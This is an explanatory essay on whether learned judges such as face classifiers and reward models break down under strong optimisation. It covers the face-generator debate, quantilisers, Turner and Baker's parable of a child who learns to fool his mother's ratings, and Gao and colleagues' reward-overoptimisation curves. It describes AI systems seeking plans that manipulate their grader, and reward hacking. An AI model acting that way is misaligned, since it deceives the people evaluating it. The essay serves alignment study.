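Face generators of the kind behind Grace's examples turn random numbers into pictures that resemble their training photographs. Each picture is a sample from a distribution of ordinary faces, rather than the picture that maximises a face score. A commenter took "the faciest possible thing" to mean the generator's most probable input, in which all the random numbers are zero. With the generator StyleGAN2-ADA, that input produced a normal face.

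Another commenter replied that the most probable input doesn't necessarily give the most probable picture, and suggested checking with a generator that can run backwards, from picture to input. Glow, a generator of that type, gave flat colours a higher density than photographs of animals and vehicles. The normal StyleGAN face therefore depends on searching for the maximum among the generator's inputs rather than among pictures.

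Critics of the analogy also thought that any version of "most probable" missed Soares's point. Someone who wants an excellent essay wants the essay that scores highest for quality, not the most probable essay, which one critic expected to be a single word. Finding it requires a measure of quality that still works during a hard search for high scores.

The best reply to this was that a system could plan the way image generators draw. One model would learn which plans are realistic, a judge would rate them, and the system would sample realistic plans with good ratings. Classifier guidance in diffusion models works similarly. The commenter who proposed this expected such a planner to fail differently. With a weak judge, it might produce the equivalent of a realistic picture of a corpse when someone had asked for a happy person, but not a grotesque image that merely scored well. Retraining the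 judge as the planner improved would reduce that risk.

The other side replied that such a system gives up quality to stay typical. The loss is small when the goal is a face, because faces are common in the training data. It might be large when the goal is a cure for a disease or an unusually good future, which would look strange by present standards.

Suppose that one realistic plan in 1,000 is good enough, and that the judge accepts all of these but also wrongly accepts one plan in 100,000. About 99% of the accepted plans are then good. If the task is harder, so that only one plan in 100 million is good enough, and the judge's error rate stays the same, only about one accepted plan in 1,000 is good. Errors now outnumber successes because good plans are so rare, even though all the accepted plans are realistic and the system did not search for errors on purpose.

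One proposed compromise is a quantiliser, which picks at random from, say, the top-rated 1% of plans that a person might produce. This makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it was before. If one in a million of the original plans would be disastrous, the chance of picking a disastrous one is at most one in 10,000. But a harmful plan might be fairly common among the originals and also get a good rating. One example from the discussion was a plan to build an AI that maximises some score, which a person could well try.

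The commenter who made the point about quality also made a testable prediction: if a diffusion model were trained on every kind of image except ones with faces, using a classifier to guide it towards faces would be very difficult or impossible, and the results would be weird and nightmarish.

There seems to be no published test of this, and the nearest results are mixed. The generators of Nguyen and colleagues sometimes failed to produce images of categories missing from their training, such as giraffes, but they could produce rooms, probably because rooms appeared in the backgrounds of the training photographs. A fair test would therefore have to remove faces from the backgrounds too, then compare the resulting generator with one trained on an equally large set that included faces. It would also need an accurate face classifier, because an inaccurate one could also cause a poor picture.

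### Agents that look for high grades

In 2022, Alex Turner and Garrett Baker agreed with Soares that a learned judge would fail under a powerful search, but they concluded instead that nobody should build an agent that runs one. They criticised designs in which an actor proposes plans, a grader rates them, and the actor's only aim is a high rating. Such an actor has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, so it would be unsafe even if its task were as simple as moving one strawberry.

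Their argument uses a parable about a mother who wants her child to work hard and behave well. In one version, the child comes to care about doing both. In the other, he cares only about what his mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour. The two children act alike at first. As the second child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives higher ratings to plans that involve spending time near the teacher. Eventually he may find some strange sequence of scribbles that gets an enormous rating, which the first child has no reason to look for.

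The underlying problem is the optimiser's curse, the tendency of the highest-rated option to be one whose rating is too high. Suppose all the options are equally good and every rating has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The top rating is then too high by about 0.85 on average with three options and about 4.9 with a million, so the overestimate grows slowly as options are added. Turner and Baker accept that the curse hardly matters to someone choosing between three research projects. The danger comes from a few options with far larger errors, such as a plan that manipulates the person doing the rating, because a search through all possible plans will find them.

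They also rejected several proposed fixes. They argued that making the grader more intelligent along with the actor doesn't help much, because evaluating a plan is no longer easier than producing one when the producer knows how the grading works. A quantiliser requires somebody to choose the original distribution of plans and the cut-off, and there may be no choice that gives mostly good plans.

They did not object to using a grader during training to teach a system to care about the task itself. A commenter on Grace's essay made the same distinction in answer to Soares. People have some ability to recognise a potential friend, but they don't look for whatever would trigger it most strongly. An AI system could likewise use a concept of a face, or of a good outcome, without searching for whatever activates that concept most strongly.

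This is a good reason not to treat the maximal-stimulus image as a forecast of what any system with learned values would do. It doesn't explain how to get the first child instead of the second. Both get good grades while the mother can still judge them correctly, so she can't tell from their grades which child she has. Grace made a related argument that many useful systems may only loosely resemble maximisers. Companies might prefer such systems, as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Soares replied that such systems could exist but wouldn't matter, presumably because other people would build stronger ones.

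### Can training remove the errors?

If training could produce a judge without such errors, even a powerful search would be safe. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Zack Davis discusses whether this is possible and quotes a 2018 exchange between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher.

Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns, meaning special inputs that look ordinary but get the wrong answer, as adversarial examples do. He didn't think any realistic increase in computing power would remove them. He also doubted that anyone would have a competitive training method that avoids them by the time people were trying to build artificial general intelligence with machine learning. He said Ian Goodfellow, who had worked on adversarial examples, should get $1 billion if he could make good use of it.

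Christiano thought the most likely explanation was that a network must be larger and train on more data to correctly classify every slightly changed version of an image than to classify most of them. He expected that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Davis leans towards Christiano, though he says he is no expert. He was most impressed by Gaziv and colleagues' finding that image changes computed on robust classifiers also change what people see. If changes that fool the network also fool people, the network's categories must have moved closer to ours. He still thinks good results on natural inputs would not make a judge safe to use in an enormous search for unnatural ones. From Grace's faces he had concluded only that a learned system is unlikely to leave out one crucial thing.

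Later results don't settle the bet. Robust classifiers do need more capacity, as Christiano expected, and have improved a great deal. But even the most robust ImageNet classifier in Bunzel's comparison still makes many more mistakes when images are changed slightly. Companies are now openly trying to build general intelligence, so Yudkowsky's prediction about timing has held so far for image classifiers. His claim that computing power can't solve the problem remains untested, because nobody has trained a robust classifier with anything like the resources used for the largest language models.

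Commenters on Davis's essay disagreed about whether size alone would help. One cited ViT-22B, an image classifier that goes by an object's shape instead of its texture 87% of the time when the two conflict, compared with 96% for people. Others questioned whether size was the cause. The commenter who cited ViT-22B also said that adversarial examples still exist for such networks but look less strange.

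Another commenter gave a more basic objection to applying adversarial training to human values. The method relies on slightly altered pictures keeping their labels, but there is no comparable rule for plans, because changing one step can turn a good plan into a terrible one. The alternative is to ask people about each new plan, which is slow and expensive. A plan might also fool them.

### Measuring what happens to a reward model

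Evidence from language models is more relevant to the alignment problem than evidence from images, because people train language models to get high ratings from a learned judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as that training continues. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, because collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much.

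1. Take a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treat its scores as the truth. This is the gold model.
2. Have it compare 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model.
3. Train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. These are the proxies.
4. Optimise a language model's answers for a high proxy score.
5. Check how the gold score changes.

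The proxy score was optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, the language model is trained to write answers that score higher on the proxy. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. For best-of-n, there is an exact formula. Rank all possible answers by proxy score, and let u be the fraction that score lower than a given answer. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1, whereas the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected answers gives

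KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Picking the best of 1,000 answers therefore gives a divergence of 5.9, and picking the best of 60,000 gives 10.0. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold scores fitted

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the size of the proxy, among other things. A score of zero is the original model's average. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

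The table shows the best-of-n curve for α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are invented values chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0.00 |

With these values, choosing from 150 answers is better than choosing from 60,000, and choosing from 24 million is no better than taking the first answer. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score returns to zero at four times the divergence where it peaked, whatever the values of α and β. For reinforcement learning, the factor is e², or about 7.4. These results follow from the fitted formulas, and Gao and colleagues did not test them at every proxy size.

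Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. The researchers were surprised that a larger language model did not over-optimise more. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. This is mildly reassuring about more capable optimisers, though it compares only two sizes and both used the same search methods.

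The decline also rules out the simple explanation that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, where the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. In that case, if the proxy score is 4 points above average, we should expect the gold score to be 2 points above average, because half of the gain is noise. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall. As Gao and colleagues point out, the fall they observed needs either a different kind of noise or a different kind of failure. One possibility is that the proxy score stops tracking the gold score for unusual answers, which is the step that Soares's argument depends on.

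The gold model was also a learned judge, built much like the proxies. If they shared a blind spot, the experiment could not detect it. The results show how two learned judges diverge under optimisation, but a learned judge could diverge further from real human preferences.

### Later work on the same curve

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that quality rises and then falls with this method too. Quality here means how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human-written ones. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

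This bears on Turner and Baker's proposal, because removing the separate grader did not remove the problem, at least for these methods. The training data still contained only a limited set of comparisons, and the models, especially the smaller ones, learned too much from simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length during training changed the results but did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse. However, these models were not agents making plans, so the result doesn't show that a system trained to care about a task would behave like the second child.

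*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies the curve theoretically, treating the divergence as a budget and considering how it should depend on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. This framing of the practical problem is useful because a developer can't see the gold score and has to decide in advance when to stop.

A similar gap between two measures appears in image generation, though without a fitted curve. The robust classifier's images scored higher than BigGAN's on Inception Score but resembled real photographs much less.

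### How close the analogy is

Searches for maximal-stimulus images are far stronger than the searches in these language experiments. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a divergence of 10. In the toy problem with 10,000 pixels, reaching the score of the full-contrast pattern took a divergence of about 43,500, and best-of-n sampling would need about e^43,500 pictures to match it. The number of tries alone is a poor guide to a search's strength, because SPOOF also used only about 50,000 tries per class but built on each success. Reinforcement learning also builds on earlier steps. Gao and colleagues found that its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas the divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n.

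A moderately over-optimised language model should therefore give worse answers than it did at its peak, but not meaningless text. An AI system that searched as hard as gradient ascent does on pixels would produce results more like the fooling images. Nobody has shown how a search through real-world plans would compare in strength.

Constraints also work differently for images and language models. An image prior can lead the search to a different peak, producing a recognisable volcano instead of noise with a similar score. The usual constraint on language models is a penalty on divergence from the original model. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked like stopping early. It limited how far the search went but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, such a penalty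 can prevent the worst outcomes but does not make it possible to optimise any further.

In nearly all these experiments, the judge stayed fixed during the search. Developers can instead collect people's ratings of the new answers and retrain the judge. Face generators like StyleGAN similarly learn alongside a discriminator that keeps learning. One commenter in the face discussion predicted that the faces would become strange if the discriminator stopped learning while the generator continued.

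Retraining on fooling images failed on handwritten digits and had some success on ImageNet. In both cases, labelling the new images correctly was easy, because anyone can see that a grid of coloured shapes is not a remote control. Retraining a judge of plans in the same way would need people who can recognise a bad plan that looks good.

The mistakes would also have to be tolerable. Erdil compared a face generator that fails once in a million pictures with an AI system that makes one catastrophic decision in a million. The generator's owner can look at the bad face, correct the model and carry on. If a single error could be a disaster, the judge has to be right before the search begins, and even a very low average error rate can't guarantee that.
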